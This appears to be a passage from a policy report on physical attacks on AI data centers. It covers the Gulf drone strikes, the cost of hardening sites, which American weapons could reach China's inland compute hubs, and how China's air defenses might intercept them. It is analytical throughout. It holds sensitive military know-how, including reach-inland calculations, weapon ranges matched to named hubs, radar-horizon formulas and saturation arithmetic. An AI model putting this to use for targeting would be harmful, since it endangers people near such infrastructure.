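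### How a large AI campus differs

None of the damaged Amazon sites was a giant AI campus. Iran threatened the Stargate campus in the UAE, a $30 billion AI project, but did not carry out the threat.

Destroying a giant campus would take many more hits. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the U.S. Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, write that a traditional data center uses 20 megawatts or more. A one-gigawatt campus can use up to 50 times as much, and its equipment is spread over many buildings. A drone that sets fire to one building may leave the others running, so an attacker would have to repeat Iran's success many times in the same place, against defenders who know where the next drones are heading.

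But each successful hit on an AI data center would cost the owner more. According to Vogt and Kollars, a rack of ordinary servers draws 5 to 15 kilowatts, while a rack of AI chips draws over 100. Epoch AI estimated that an AI data center typically costs $29 billion per gigawatt, so a 100-kilowatt rack and its share of the building would cost about $2.9 million. The owner would also have to find replacement chips, which would be harder in China than in the United States.

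A large AI training run is harder to move than a bank's website. Cloud customers could restore their backups in any region with spare capacity, because each needed only a small part of it. A large training run can occupy more than 100,000 chips that have to work together, and few places have that many, let alone that many idle. The developer would probably not lose the model itself, since engineers save copies of its state during training and can store them elsewhere. But resuming the run at another campus would displace the work already under way there. The pooling described in the previous section would also displace other work, but on government orders.

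The greatest difference is distance. Dubai and Bahrain are roughly 150 to 250 kilometers from Iran's coast, so a cheap drone launched from Iran can reach them. Hohhot is at least 450 kilometers from the nearest sea, and an American attacker would first have to bring its weapons across the Pacific. A Chinese attacker would also have to cross the Pacific to strike the United States. Vogt and Kollars think being inside the United States or China protects data centers from all but the most aggressive attacks. The Gulf strikes are therefore good evidence of what happens to a data center after a weapon reaches it, but they provide very little evidence about whether a weapon would reach one in Guizhou or Ohio.

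### Whether builders kept building

As discussed in the previous section, a strike could do more harm by frightening investors than by destroying chips, but investors in the Gulf have mostly kept building. EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of major AI projects has continued without broad stoppages, despite further fighting and a sharp rise in insurance costs. An Oracle executive said in October that Oracle would have added a couple of data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia over the previous six months and had more coming, according to The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026).

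Some in the industry also seem hesitant about the region. By September, OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the fifth of a five-gigawatt UAE campus that it planned to use, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, though the delay may have other causes. Tahir Gok, a consultant on digital infrastructure in the region, had called the Middle East one of the most robust data center markets but was now waiting to see what happens.

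Gulf builders have lost a few buildings to drones. A campaign that destroyed dozens of campuses would test investors' willingness to keep investing much more severely, but it would also give the government under attack a stronger reason to pay for replacements. On this evidence, an attacker should not count on fear to stop construction.

### What hardening would cost and achieve

Most data centers have fences, guards and cameras to keep out intruders. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists reinforced construction, underground facilities, drone jamming and air defense systems as measures against air attack. It calls them costly, without giving a price, and expresses doubt that they would reliably protect a site against sustained swarms of cheap drones or the loss of outside power. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy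 at the National Security Council under President Biden, has suggested that data centers in the Middle East may need missile defense.

UAE officials have hinted at building data centers underground, which would raise the cost. A five-gigawatt campus costs about $145 billion by Epoch AI's typical figure, so each 1% that hardening adds is nearly $1.5 billion. An air defense missile battery might also cost about $1.5 billion, but it could protect other things nearby as well.

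The UAE is also considering spreading the five-gigawatt campus across multiple sites around the country, according to the Reuters report that EnterpriseAM cites. An attacker would then have to hit more sites to do the same damage, but training would be less efficient. Oracle has tried secrecy and is reluctant to say where all its Gulf data centers are. Secrecy may hide an ordinary data center for a while, but it is unlikely to hide a campus that uses as much power as a city.

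Hardening a data center deep inside a large country would mean protecting it against different weapons than in the Gulf. Gulf data centers have to withstand large numbers of fairly cheap drones. An attacker striking from across an ocean has to use much more expensive weapons, and it has fewer of them. These weapons also tend to carry heavier warheads, so a roof that stops a light drone may not stop them. But if reinforcement means each building takes two hits instead of one, the attacker has to use twice as many of its scarce long-range weapons.

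## Which American weapons can reach China's interior

### The reach calculation

How far an American weapon can reach into China depends on where it starts as well as how far it flies. For a missile launched at sea, or from an aircraft over the sea, the basic calculation is a subtraction:

reach inland = range of the weapon − distance from the coast at launch

If a ship or aircraft has to stay 500 nautical miles (926 kilometers) off the Chinese coast to survive, a missile with a range of 1,600 kilometers can fly about 670 kilometers inland. That would be enough to reach parts of Guizhou but not Chengdu-Chongqing. If the launcher has to stay 800 nautical miles (1,482 kilometers) away, the same missile reaches less than 120 kilometers inland, which covers little more than the coastal cities.

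In a Mitchell Institute (2026) paper on long-range airpower, Mark Gunzinger, a retired Air Force colonel, and Heather Penney write that aircraft without stealth, the shaping and coatings that make an aircraft hard to see on radar, must launch weapons from roughly 500 nautical miles or more off China's coast. Elsewhere in the paper they use 800 nautical miles. Both distances reflect judgments about acceptable risk rather than physical limits, so a commander willing to lose ships or aircraft could launch from closer.

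The subtraction gives a best case because it assumes a straight flight over the nearest stretch of coast. The sea nearest the Inner Mongolia hub is the Bohai, and the sea nearest the Guizhou hub is the Gulf of Tonkin, which has the Chinese island of Hainan on its eastern side. A ship that stayed 926 kilometers from every part of the Chinese coast, including Hainan, would generally be a few hundred kilometers farther from those two hubs than the subtraction implies.

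For bombers, the combat radius matters instead, because the crew has to come home.

### What the United States has in late 2026

The table assumes that every weapon survives its flight, an assumption the next section examines. The hub regions in the last column are based on published ranges and rough map measurements, assuming that ships and non-stealth aircraft launch their weapons from 926 kilometers offshore.

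| System | Published range | Launchers in late 2026 | Hub regions within reach in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-2 stealth bomber | About 11,100 km without refueling | 19 aircraft | All eight |
| B-21 stealth bomber | Not published | Two flying test aircraft | All eight, once in service |
| JASSM-ER cruise missile, from aircraft | More than 926 km | 122 bombers without stealth, plus fighters | The seaward edge of the coastal hubs, at best |
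| Tomahawk cruise missile, from ships and submarines | 1,852 km or more | More than 70 destroyers and about 50 attack submarines | The three coastal hubs; Guizhou and Inner Mongolia near the limit; more from submarines close to the coast |
| Tomahawk, from Army ground launchers | Same | A few batteries | The three coastal hubs and, near the limit, Guizhou, if Japan and the Philippines both host launchers |
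| Dark Eagle hypersonic missile (Army) | 2,775 or 3,500 km | One battery with four launchers | All eight from Japan or the northern Philippines; at most two coastal hubs from Guam |
| Conventional Prompt Strike hypersonic missile (Navy) | Same missile as Dark Eagle | None before the late 2020s | All eight |

The Air Force has 141 bombers, according to the Mitchell Institute: 76 B-52s, 46 B-1s and 19 B-2s. Only the B-2 is stealthy enough to attempt to fly deep into China and strike a target there. Sixteen of the 19 B-2s belong to combat units, and the rest are used for training, testing and similar purposes. Gunzinger and Penney estimate that the B-2 fleet could fly five or six long-range combat sorties (each one flight by one aircraft) a day, which is about 40 a week.

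The B-21 is the B-2's successor. *B-21 Raider Has Released Its First Weapon* (Trevithick, 2026) reported on November 13 that a test aircraft had recently released a weapon for the first time. The Air Force hopes to bring the B-21 into service in 2027, a schedule Trevithick calls aggressive because only two of six planned test aircraft are flying. The B-21 is smaller than the B-2 and carries less, so replacing B-2s one for one would reduce the weight of bombs the fleet can deliver.

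In September, the general who commands the bombers announced that the Air Force would keep both the B-1 and the B-2 flying longer than planned, but he did not say how much longer (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force to extend service of B-1, B-2 bombers, official says*). Many analysts had expected the older bombers to retire before enough B-21s arrived, and the Mitchell paper had warned in February that the bomber fleet might shrink to a new low by 2033.

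The main conventional **air-launched cruise missile** is the Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile (JASSM). The original version flies about 370 kilometers, and the extended-range version, JASSM-ER, flies more than 926. A JASSM-ER launched from a B-52 926 kilometers offshore can therefore reach the coast but not much farther inland. If launched from 1,482 kilometers offshore, it would fall more than 500 kilometers short of the coast, unless its true range is far above the published minimum.

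The Air Force retired its longer-range conventional cruise missile, a version of the nuclear missile that B-52s carry, in 2019. The long-range cruise missile in development for the B-21 is nuclear. A stealth bomber can also release the JASSM-ER after crossing the coast, so the crew doesn't have to fly through the last several hundred kilometers of defended airspace, but this requires the same scarce bombers.

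**Tomahawks.** The Tomahawk is a cruise missile that the Navy fires from destroyers, cruisers and submarines. By subtraction, a Tomahawk fired from 926 kilometers offshore can reach 926 kilometers inland, enough to hit the coastal hubs. Inner Mongolia and Guizhou are also nominally within reach, but both are close to the missile's limit after allowing for the Bohai and Hainan. From 1,482 kilometers offshore, it can reach only 370 kilometers inland, which covers only the coastal hubs.

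Submarines could already threaten inland hubs with Tomahawk missiles, because they can hide much closer to the coast than destroyers can. A Tomahawk fired from 300 kilometers offshore could fly about 1,550 kilometers past the coast, and the farthest hub, in eastern Gansu, is at most about 1,300 kilometers from the sea. However, each submarine carries a limited number of missiles and has to leave the area to reload. Getting that close would also be dangerous, since much of the sea along China's coast is shallow and well watched.

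The Army has its own Tomahawk launcher, called Typhon, which it sent to the northern Philippines in 2024. A Tomahawk fired from there could reach the Greater Bay Area, the Yangtze River Delta and, near the end of its range, Guizhou. According to Janes, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in July that Typhon still faced some development risks.

**Hypersonic missiles.** The Army and Navy developed one missile together. The Army fires its version, Dark Eagle, from trailers. The Navy calls its version Conventional Prompt Strike. In both, a rocket accelerates a glider, which then maneuvers to the target.

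Official figures for the range of the Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon differ. Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026) gives 1,725 miles, or about 2,775 kilometers. Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who runs the Army's missile programs, has said 3,500 kilometers, according to TWZ. Guam, the American island territory in the western Pacific, is roughly 2,900 kilometers from the nearest part of mainland China, so a missile launched there would fall short of the mainland if the lower figure is right. With a range of 3,500 kilometers, it could reach the Yangtze River Delta and just about reach the Greater Bay Area, but none of the inland hubs. Calibre Defence quotes an Army general as saying, "I can range mainland China from Guam," which is true of the coast if the 3,500-kilometer figure is right.

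These missiles are also scarce. A battery has four launchers and up to eight missiles. Lozano said on November 19 that the first battery was fully fielded, more than three years after the Army's original date, according to UA.News' *US Army says first Dark Eagle hypersonic battery is ready*. Bloomberg had reported a month earlier that it was not. The Army expects its second battery in early 2027. It expects a third by fiscal year 2028, according to *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)*, a page from DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office. But Lockheed Martin can build only six or seven missiles a year for the Army and Navy combined, about half the Navy's target of 12, DefenseScoop (2026) reports. At that rate, filling one battery takes more than a year.

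The Navy's version would not need a land base within range. Even at the lower range figure, a ship 926 kilometers offshore could reach about 1,850 kilometers inland, far enough to hit every hub. The Navy plans to put the missile on three Zumwalt-class destroyers first, but GAO's *Navy Ship Modernization* (2026) finds that this work is 24 months behind schedule. The Navy plans to add the missile to submarines in the early 2030s.

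For now, an American attempt to destroy China's inland data centers would depend mostly on 19 B-2s, supplemented mainly by Tomahawks from submarines. But Tomahawks from many ships could reach the coastal hubs, which probably still hold a large part of China's AI computing.

### The argument for 200 stealth bombers

Gunzinger and Penney want the United States to buy at least 200 B-21s, twice the official minimum. They write about a war over Taiwan and do not discuss data centers, but much of their reasoning concerns how to strike targets deep inside China.

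They point out that China keeps aircraft, missile units and antisatellite weapons hundreds of miles inland, where most American weapons cannot reach them. From this "sanctuary", as they call it, China can keep attacking American bases and ships until it runs out of missiles. They cite earlier wars in which one side had such a refuge. In Korea, for example, the Truman administration did not let American aircraft bomb across the Yalu River, so Chinese forces could regroup on the far side.

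Stand-off weapons, they argue, cannot solve this problem for four reasons:

- Many inland targets are out of range when the launcher has to stay far offshore.
- Long-range missiles cost more than bombs, and each can be used only once. A single Dark Eagle could cost more than $40 million.
- A missile fired from far away relies on satellites, other sensors and data links to find its target. China can jam or destroy parts of that network.
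- The missiles take time to arrive and carry fairly small warheads. A cruise missile needs about 50 minutes to fly 500 nautical miles, long enough for a mobile launcher to drive off, and it cannot break into a deep bunker.

Stealth bombers avoid most of these difficulties, but Gunzinger and Penney calculate that the current fleet is far too small. About half of all bombers are ready to fly at any time, and the Air Force has to hold some back to deter a nuclear attack. They estimate that the whole force could fly about 26 long-range combat sorties a day. A war with China might require hitting 100,000 or more aimpoints, or individual target spots. One building can have several.

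Only part of this argument applies to data centers. A data center cannot move while a missile is in flight, and the attacker can locate it long before the war. Data centers have also not been built as bunkers, at least so far. The third and fourth reasons are therefore much weaker, which leaves range and cost. The number 200 does not apply either, because Gunzinger and Penney chose it for a war with tens of thousands of aimpoints. The strike model described earlier has several dozen targets, all data centers and factories. Even large campuses with many buildings would make up a small part of the 100,000.

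A much smaller bomber force could thus destroy the data centers if it had no other targets, but it would probably have others. China would retaliate for an attack on its mainland, and American commanders would then want the same bombers to strike the missile units that were hitting their bases. Each sortie against a data center would leave one fewer for those strikes.

Gunzinger and Penney are advocates as well as analysts. The Mitchell Institute is affiliated with the Air & Space Forces Association, which promotes American airpower. In their paper, they also call for at least 300 new F-47 fighters and at least $40 billion more a year for the Air Force to speed up purchases of the B-21 and other aircraft. This doesn't make the published missile ranges wrong, but it is a reason to be careful with assumptions that outsiders can't check, such as how far offshore a launcher must stay. Tomahawks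 launched from 500 nautical miles offshore cover a good deal of eastern China, but from 800 they cover little beyond the coastal provinces, which makes the case for bombers look much stronger.

Some officials with no stake in the Mitchell paper also want more bombers. The last two heads of U.S. Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, endorsed a fleet of 145 B-21s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Plans to Set New Goal for B-21 Fleet Size*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in April that the country would need "a lot more" than 100. Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported in *100 B-21 Stealth Bomber Fleet Size Target Unchanged For Now* that the official target was still 100 in February. The Air Force expects to set a new target in spring 2027.

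The United States can't reach any of these numbers soon. The Mitchell paper puts the current purchase rate at ten or fewer aircraft a year. At ten a year, 100 bombers would take a decade and 200 would take two. In February the Air Force and Northrop Grumman, the manufacturer, agreed to expand production, but even at double the rate, reaching 200 would take about ten years. If superintelligence arrives before the mid-2030s, the fleet will probably be much smaller than the one Gunzinger and Penney recommend.

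### The argument for stand-off forces

The most obvious advantage of stand-off weapons is that fewer crews and aircraft are lost. Gunzinger and Penney concede that some war games support this. The United States has 19 B-2s, so each loss would remove about 5 percent of its ability to bomb China's interior, and the B-2 has been out of production for decades. A missile lost on the way can be replaced, though slowly.

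Stand-off weapons can also be fired from many more launchers. Dozens of ships and submarines could fire Tomahawks at the same time, whereas the B-2 fleet flies only five or six sorties on a typical day. The Air Force is also developing cheaper cruise missiles that cargo planes can release on pallets. These would be most useful against targets near the coast, because the cargo planes would have to stay as far away as a B-52.

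Gunzinger and Penney reply that war games depend on their assumptions and can leave out how China would disrupt the sensors and data links that a long-range strike relies on. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to the war games they cite to support their own view. They quote General David Goldfein, a former Air Force chief, who said that forces with only stand-off weapons and expendable drones "didn't win" in a significant number of war games.

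Few people propose relying on one type of weapon. The Mitchell paper recommends a mix, with bombers making most of the strikes deep inland and missiles supporting them. For data centers, that would most naturally mean using missiles against the coastal hubs and stealth bombers against most of the inland ones. If the Navy had a few hundred longer-range Conventional Prompt Strike missiles at sea, it could attack every hub without sending a bomber, but building that many would take decades at today's production rate.

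The Air Force has about 2,000 fighters, about a fifth of them stealthy, but they could not get far into China. None has a combat radius above 700 nautical miles (1,296 kilometers) without refueling, so a fighter that refuels 926 kilometers offshore could fly at most 370 kilometers inland and still get back to its tanker. The F-47 should have a radius of more than 1,000 nautical miles (1,852 kilometers), which would extend this to at least 926 kilometers, but the Air Force does not expect the first operational aircraft until the end of 2029.

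### Tankers

The B-2 is based at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, 11,000 to 12,000 kilometers from most of China's inland hubs. It can fly about 11,100 kilometers without refueling, which is about half the round trip. The B-21 will also need tankers to make the round trip from its three planned bases, which *New US B-21 Raider stealth bomber passes major weapons milestone* (Cook, 2026) lists as Whiteman, Ellsworth in South Dakota and Dyess in Texas. In April, Air Force Global Strike Command reported that a B-21 had refueled in flight from a KC-135, a tanker designed in the 1950s.

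Tankers are about as visible on radar as airliners, so they would have to stay well away from China, but B-2s refueling from them could still reach far inland. Eastern Gansu is at most about 2,200 kilometers from a tanker 926 kilometers offshore. A round trip from the tanker is about 4,450 kilometers, or 40 percent of the distance a B-2 can fly on full tanks. Detours around air defenses would add to that, but the bomber would have plenty of fuel left. Even Xinjiang, where Chongqing wants companies to build large clusters of chips, is probably within reach.

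Keeping enough tankers over the Pacific is harder. Tankers need long runways and a lot of fuel. Fighters in the western Pacific can hardly operate without them, and the fighters that guard the United States need them too. A strike by a few B-2s would use a small share of the tanker fleet, but nightly strikes for months during a war would compete with the Air Force's other missions for tankers.

Long flights also limit how often a bomber can attack. A round trip from Missouri takes well over a day, after which the aircraft needs maintenance and the crew needs rest. Flying from Guam would cut the one-way distance to between 4,200 and 4,800 kilometers, close enough for a B-2 to reach any of the hubs and return without refueling. The same 19 aircraft could then fly more sorties. But China's ballistic missiles can reach Guam, and a B-2 parked there would be among the most valuable targets in the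 Pacific.

### Bases within range of Chinese missiles

In *Airpower and the Sino-American Contest for Military Primacy in Asia* (International Security Podcast, 2025), the political scientists Nicholas Anderson and Daryl Press describe their model of what Chinese missiles could do to American airfields during a 30-day war over Taiwan, while both air forces fight over the island. The model covers 72 airfields in maritime East Asia, of which the United States would probably use two dozen at most.

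In the model, the United States loses 300 to 400 aircraft or more in those 30 days, whether it operates from six bases or spreads out over 15 or 24. Better jamming and missile defenses reduce the losses to between 200 and 300. China destroys most of these aircraft on the ground, because one missile can scatter bomblets over an area the size of four or five soccer fields and hit several parked aircraft at once. Anderson thinks the United States would in practice withdraw after a few days of severe losses.

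They tested how much the result depended on their assumptions by changing 36 inputs one at a time, then ran the model a thousand times with all 36 varying together. The losses stayed high. The inputs that mattered most were the number and accuracy of China's missiles and the quality of American missile defenses, which are also among the hardest to determine from public sources.

The model covers short-range aircraft such as the F-35, not a bomber campaign flown from Missouri. It is still relevant to the tankers, which would have to use some of the same airfields or move to more distant ones. Press found that the best protection was hardened shelters of reinforced concrete, which force China to hit each aircraft separately. These shelters suit fighters, but a tanker is the size of an airliner, and concrete shelters for whole squadrons of them would be enormous and expensive.

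An attack on data centers might begin in very different conditions from the war in the model, where both sides are fighting from the start. If the United States wanted to stop an AI project, it could choose when to strike, and its bases would be intact on the first night. It would have to hide its preparations, though, since moving dozens of tankers and bombers across the Pacific might warn China. After the first night its bases would be under attack, so a single strike would be much easier to support than the repeated strikes on new data centers needed for a long delay.

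### Allied consent

Most of the airfields in the model belong to allies, as does the land from which Dark Eagle and Typhon would have to fire. From southern Japan or the northern Philippines, Dark Eagle could reach all eight hubs even at the lower of its two published ranges. Guam is American territory, but it is too far away for Dark Eagle to reach any of the inland hubs. The Army first deployed Dark Eagle overseas in July 2025, to Australia, according to European Security & Defence (2025). Northern Australia is about 4,000 kilometers from the Chinese mainland, which is beyond both published ranges.

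Japan and the Philippines would have good reasons not to let the United States launch strikes from their territory. A 1960 agreement requires the United States to consult Japan before launching combat operations from bases there, except in Japan's own defense. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said in 2023 that the Philippines would not let the United States use Philippine bases for offensive action. Either government might change its mind if China attacked Taiwan or the host country itself. A strike to stop a Chinese AI project would be harder to justify because China would not have attacked anyone. It would also risk retaliation by Chinese missiles, which could reach the host country within minutes.

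The United States does not need permission to launch from its own ships, submarines and territory, so an ally's refusal would not stop a B-2 from flying from Missouri or a submarine from firing Tomahawks. But a refusal would rule out strikes on the inland hubs with the Army's missiles, at least until the Navy has the same missile at sea. Tankers would also have to operate from farther back, in Guam, Hawaii and Alaska, so each bomber would need more of them and the United States could fly fewer sorties.

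## Getting through China's air and missile defenses

The ranges in the previous section are based on the assumption that every weapon survives its flight. But the weapons have to cross China's integrated air defense, and how many get through depends on how well the parts of that system work together.

### From detection to interception

Defenders have to complete five steps to shoot down an aircraft or missile. A radar or other sensor detects it. Operators then track it, measuring its position often enough to predict where it will be. A command post assigns it to a fighter or missile battery that is in a position to hit it. The pilot or battery crew fires at it. Finally, the defenders assess whether it is still flying and needs another shot.

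Each step in shooting down a target depends on the one before, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the defenders detect 90 percent of targets, track 90 percent of those well, assign 90 percent of those to a battery in time and hit 70 percent of the ones they fire at. With these invented figures, they would shoot down 51 percent of all targets. Linking the sensors raises the figures, because a battery can use a track from a radar hundreds of kilometers away and switch on its own radar only at the last moment.

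Stealth makes aircraft harder to detect and track. The distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft varies with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar waves. A radar that could detect an ordinary bomber at 400 kilometers would detect one with a ten-thousandth of the cross-section at 40. This shorter range opens gaps between radars whose coverage would otherwise overlap, and it leaves the defenders less time for every later step.

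A cruise missile gets a similar advantage from flying below the radar's horizon. The usual approximation for the distance to that horizon is

*d* ≈ 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

where *d* is in kilometers, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the antenna and the target in meters. With a 20-meter antenna and a missile flying at 50 meters, *d* is about 48 kilometers. At 900 kilometers an hour the missile covers that distance in a little over three minutes, and the crew has to finish the other steps before then. The same radar could in principle detect a bomber at 12,000 meters from 470 kilometers away.

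Height helps the defender just as much. At 9,000 meters, an early-warning aircraft, which carries a large radar to watch for other aircraft, has a line of sight to the same low missile from up to about 420 kilometers away. But the radar may not detect a small missile against hills and buildings until it is much closer.

A faster weapon leaves the defenders less time for all five steps. A hypersonic weapon at an altitude of 40 kilometers rises above a ground radar's horizon more than 800 kilometers away and covers that distance in under nine minutes. The crew still has more time than against the low cruise missile, but few interceptors are fast and agile enough to hit a weapon that maneuvers at such speeds.

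A large attack uses up the defender's interceptors. If a battery has 32 interceptors ready and fires two at each incoming weapon, it has none left for the seventeenth until the crew reloads. Decoys also use up interceptors if the crew cannot distinguish them from real weapons.

### What China has built

China's air defenses were large but obsolete when the Soviet Union collapsed. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Advances in PLA Air Defense Capabilities Challenge Strategic Balance in Asia*, they relied mostly on 1960s and 1970s technology and could do little against modern American aircraft and cruise missiles. The article forecast that within a decade the network might keep out every Western combat aircraft then deployed except the B-2 and the F-22. It seems to predate the F-35's entry into service.

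China has since done much of what that forecast assumed. In *China's Air Defense Radar Industrial Base*, a study for the U.S. Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, Hundman (2025) compared satellite images of 434 known Chinese radar sites, taken from about 2019 onward, and saw maintenance or upgrades at 173 of them. At 130 of those, the changes suggested new or replaced radars, or more room for mobile radars and missiles. He concludes that American forces would have difficulty penetrating the network without their most advanced stealth, long-range and hypersonic systems.

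**Radars.** Most Chinese radars use designs from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s, and the military is gradually replacing them with newer ones. The mobile radars can detect targets up to 650 kilometers away. China also has over-the-horizon radars, some of which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere, with ranges of 800 to 3,000 kilometers. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), says these can probably detect ships and aircraft well out into the western Pacific. They locate targets only roughly but could warn China that bombers or tankers were on their way.

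China has also put considerable effort into low-frequency radars, whose waves are a meter or more long. A stealth aircraft's shape hides it best from the much shorter waves used to guide missiles. When a wave is about as long as a tail fin, the fin reflects it strongly, whatever the fin's shape. Hundman identifies five likely sites of one new low-frequency radar design, all on the coast or on islands, each with a range of about 300 kilometers. In 2024 China added another counter-stealth radar on an island in the South China Sea, according to the Department of War.

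Long waves make a radar less precise. The width of a radar beam is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, multiplied by the distance. A two-meter wave from a 20-meter antenna therefore makes a beam about 30 kilometers wide at a distance of 300 kilometers. Engineers can get a better estimate by processing the signal, but a missile has to pass within tens of meters of an aircraft to destroy it. Hundman cites an assessment by Janes that such radars cannot effectively direct weapons. They would instead follow an aircraft until it came close to a missile battery with a more precise radar. That can be enough to bring down a stealth aircraft, as when a Serbian battery shot down an American F-117 in 1999 after first detecting it with an old low-frequency radar.

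**Aircraft.** China's newest early-warning aircraft, the KJ-3000, first flew in 2024, according to the Department of War. China intends it to identify and track advanced stealth aircraft. As of early 2025, Hundman had found no firm confirmation that it existed. China has also flown a large drone, the Divine Eagle, which Chinese reports describe as a way to detect stealth targets early.

Chinese fighters can threaten the tankers supporting a strike far from the coast. The Department of War says the J-16 fighter, armed with the long-range PL-17 missile, has a total reach of 1,400 kilometers against high-value aircraft, a category that includes tankers. The tankers in the previous section, waiting 926 kilometers offshore, would be well within that reach. If they waited 1,500 kilometers offshore, a B-2 would have to fly about 5,600 kilometers from the tanker to eastern Gansu and back, roughly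 half its unrefueled range. It could still make the trip, but with less fuel to spare for detours.

**Surface-to-air missiles.** The air force operates the long-range batteries, and the army has medium- and short-range ones. *PLAA Combined Arms Brigade Air Defense Operations*, an infographic on Chinese army tactics, calls the combination "very dense and well-equipped". But the army's batteries belong to brigades and mainly protect troops in the field, so they would defend a data center only if it were near them or commanders moved them there.

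**Missile defense.** China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the warning, according to the Department of War. A smaller rocket such as Dark Eagle's burns less brightly, but the satellites might well detect it too.

China has displayed at least two interceptors for use against the fastest weapons. The Department of War thinks the HQ-19 may be able to hit hypersonic gliders as well as ballistic missiles. The larger HQ-29, which China paraded in September 2025, is probably for targets outside the atmosphere, according to China Daily. It would then be of little use against a glider, which spends most of its flight inside it. In the same article, China Daily called a Chinese hypersonic glider "virtually impossible to intercept by previous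 air-defense missiles." If so, China's own older air-defense missiles would have little chance against an American glider.

It is less clear how well this equipment would work together. Hundman finds that brigades can link radars of several types and that China can probably combine data from across the country into one picture. But the Chinese services have often shared information poorly, and he could not establish which radars contribute to the picture or who receives it. The radars also work fairly independently and send their data to a central point, so each one adjusts its search only slightly in response to what the others detect.

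The crews have no wartime experience either, because China's armed forces have not fought a war for decades. The Department of War also describes corruption investigations in every service and links corruption to equipment failures, including faulty lids on missile silos. In March 2024 a vice chairman of China's top military body complained of poor equipment and false reports. If air defense crews hide faults from their superiors, the superiors may not learn of them until an attack. But corruption may be worse in some units than others, so an attacker could not count on it having weakened the defenses along any particular route.

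### The interior and the coast

The coast is almost certainly better defended than the interior. China's military planning concentrates on Taiwan and the island chain that runs from Japan to the Malay Peninsula, so the greatest threat from the air comes from the east and south. The known low-frequency sites also face east and south. Warships with their own radars and missiles can add to the land defenses along the coast, but nothing comparable can support Gansu.

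China's interior does have air defenses, though. Hundman describes radar coverage of China's airspace as comprehensive, and the Mitchell Institute calls the interior defended. In 2021, Chinese state media reported that army air defense units in western China were practicing as part of an air force command network. China would also want to protect the large cities, air bases and missile forces it has inland.

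The number of radar sites is a poor guide to the number of missile batteries, because a radar can cover a region that no battery can defend. Without a count of batteries by region, it is hard to tell whether they are two times or ten times as dense along the coast as inland.

It is also unclear whether China has assigned any batteries to data centers. Hundman and the Department of War mostly describe Chinese forces by command, base and brigade, not by what each battery protects. Data centers around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou still benefit from the defenses of those cities, which China would make a top priority to protect. American weapons can reach these hubs most easily, but each weapon probably has a lower chance of getting through the defenses there than at other hubs.

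### Depth against size

The distance from the coast to China's inland data centers gives the defenders time. At 900 kilometers an hour, a cruise missile needs 30 to 50 minutes to fly from the coast to the Guizhou hub and 60 to nearly 90 minutes to reach eastern Gansu. A missile launched from a ship 926 kilometers offshore would already have flown for about an hour before reaching the coast. A B-2 would spend two to three hours over China flying to eastern Gansu and back out. Early-warning aircraft can patrol over the interior in relative safety, and fighters from one base after another can join the search.

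More time means more chances to engage. If the defenders have a probability *k* of shooting down a weapon at each opportunity, and there are *n* opportunities, the weapon survives with probability

(1 − *k*)^*n*

If *k* is 20 percent, 80 percent of weapons survive one opportunity, 51 percent survive three and 26 percent survive six. A defense that looks weak at any one place could therefore stop most of an attack on the far interior.

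The formula is too simple because it treats each opportunity as independent. A missile that passes one radar unnoticed because it flies low will probably pass the next for the same reason, so the later opportunities may never arise. But once a fighter or an early-warning aircraft has found the missile, every battery ahead of it can prepare. Outcomes would therefore be more extreme than the formula predicts, with some groups of missiles getting through nearly intact and others losing almost all their missiles.

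China's size, about 9.6 million square kilometers, makes it harder to defend. A battery that can hit high-flying aircraft 200 kilometers away covers about 126,000 square kilometers, so 77 batteries could cover the country if their areas didn't overlap. Against a missile flying at 50 meters, the horizon limits the battery's own radar to 48 kilometers. Covering the country would then take more than 1,300 batteries, and China almost certainly has far fewer.

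Radar coverage has the same problem. If all 434 sites that Hundman examined had 20-meter antennas on flat ground, together they could detect that missile over at most a third of China. Many are on mountaintops, which greatly extends their range. An antenna 500 meters above the surrounding plain could detect the same missile up to about 120 kilometers away, although the mountains around it may create new blind spots.

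But China does not have to defend all of its territory to defend its data centers. With a small part of its forces, it could place a long-range battery and several short-range ones at each of the ten planned clusters. This would be harder where the important buildings are scattered over hundreds of kilometers, and it would not protect the many smaller sites outside the clusters. For the large inland sites that an attacker would most want to destroy, though, China's size is a much smaller obstacle to defense than it seems.

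China might not make that deployment before a first strike, because every battery it moves to Guizhou or Ningxia is one it cannot use near Taiwan or around its air bases. After a strike, the choice would be easier. According to the Mitchell Institute, the 16 American bombers in the 1942 Doolittle Raid did little damage, but Japan kept four fighter groups at home to guard against another raid. Much of China's newer air defense equipment is mobile, so China could reinforce the hubs within days. An attacker could exploit the gaps in such a large country's defenses mostly on the first night. An attempt to hold back Chinese AI for years would face better defenses with each attack.

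### How detectable stealth bombers are

The largest unknown is how far away Chinese radars can detect a B-2 or a B-21. The United States keeps the radar cross-sections of both aircraft secret, and how strongly each aircraft reflects radar also depends on the viewing angle and the wavelength. China is just as secretive about how its radars perform in realistic tests.

Public claims about whether American stealth aircraft can evade China's air defenses come largely from people with something to gain. Some reports say China's YLC-8B radar can track American stealth fighters continuously at long range. Chinese researchers say their low-frequency radars can find stealth aircraft without the aircraft detecting the radars. China has reason to welcome such claims because it exports air defense radars and wants to deter attacks. The Mitchell Institute says American stealth bombers can survive in heavily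 defended airspace, and it wants Congress to buy more of them.

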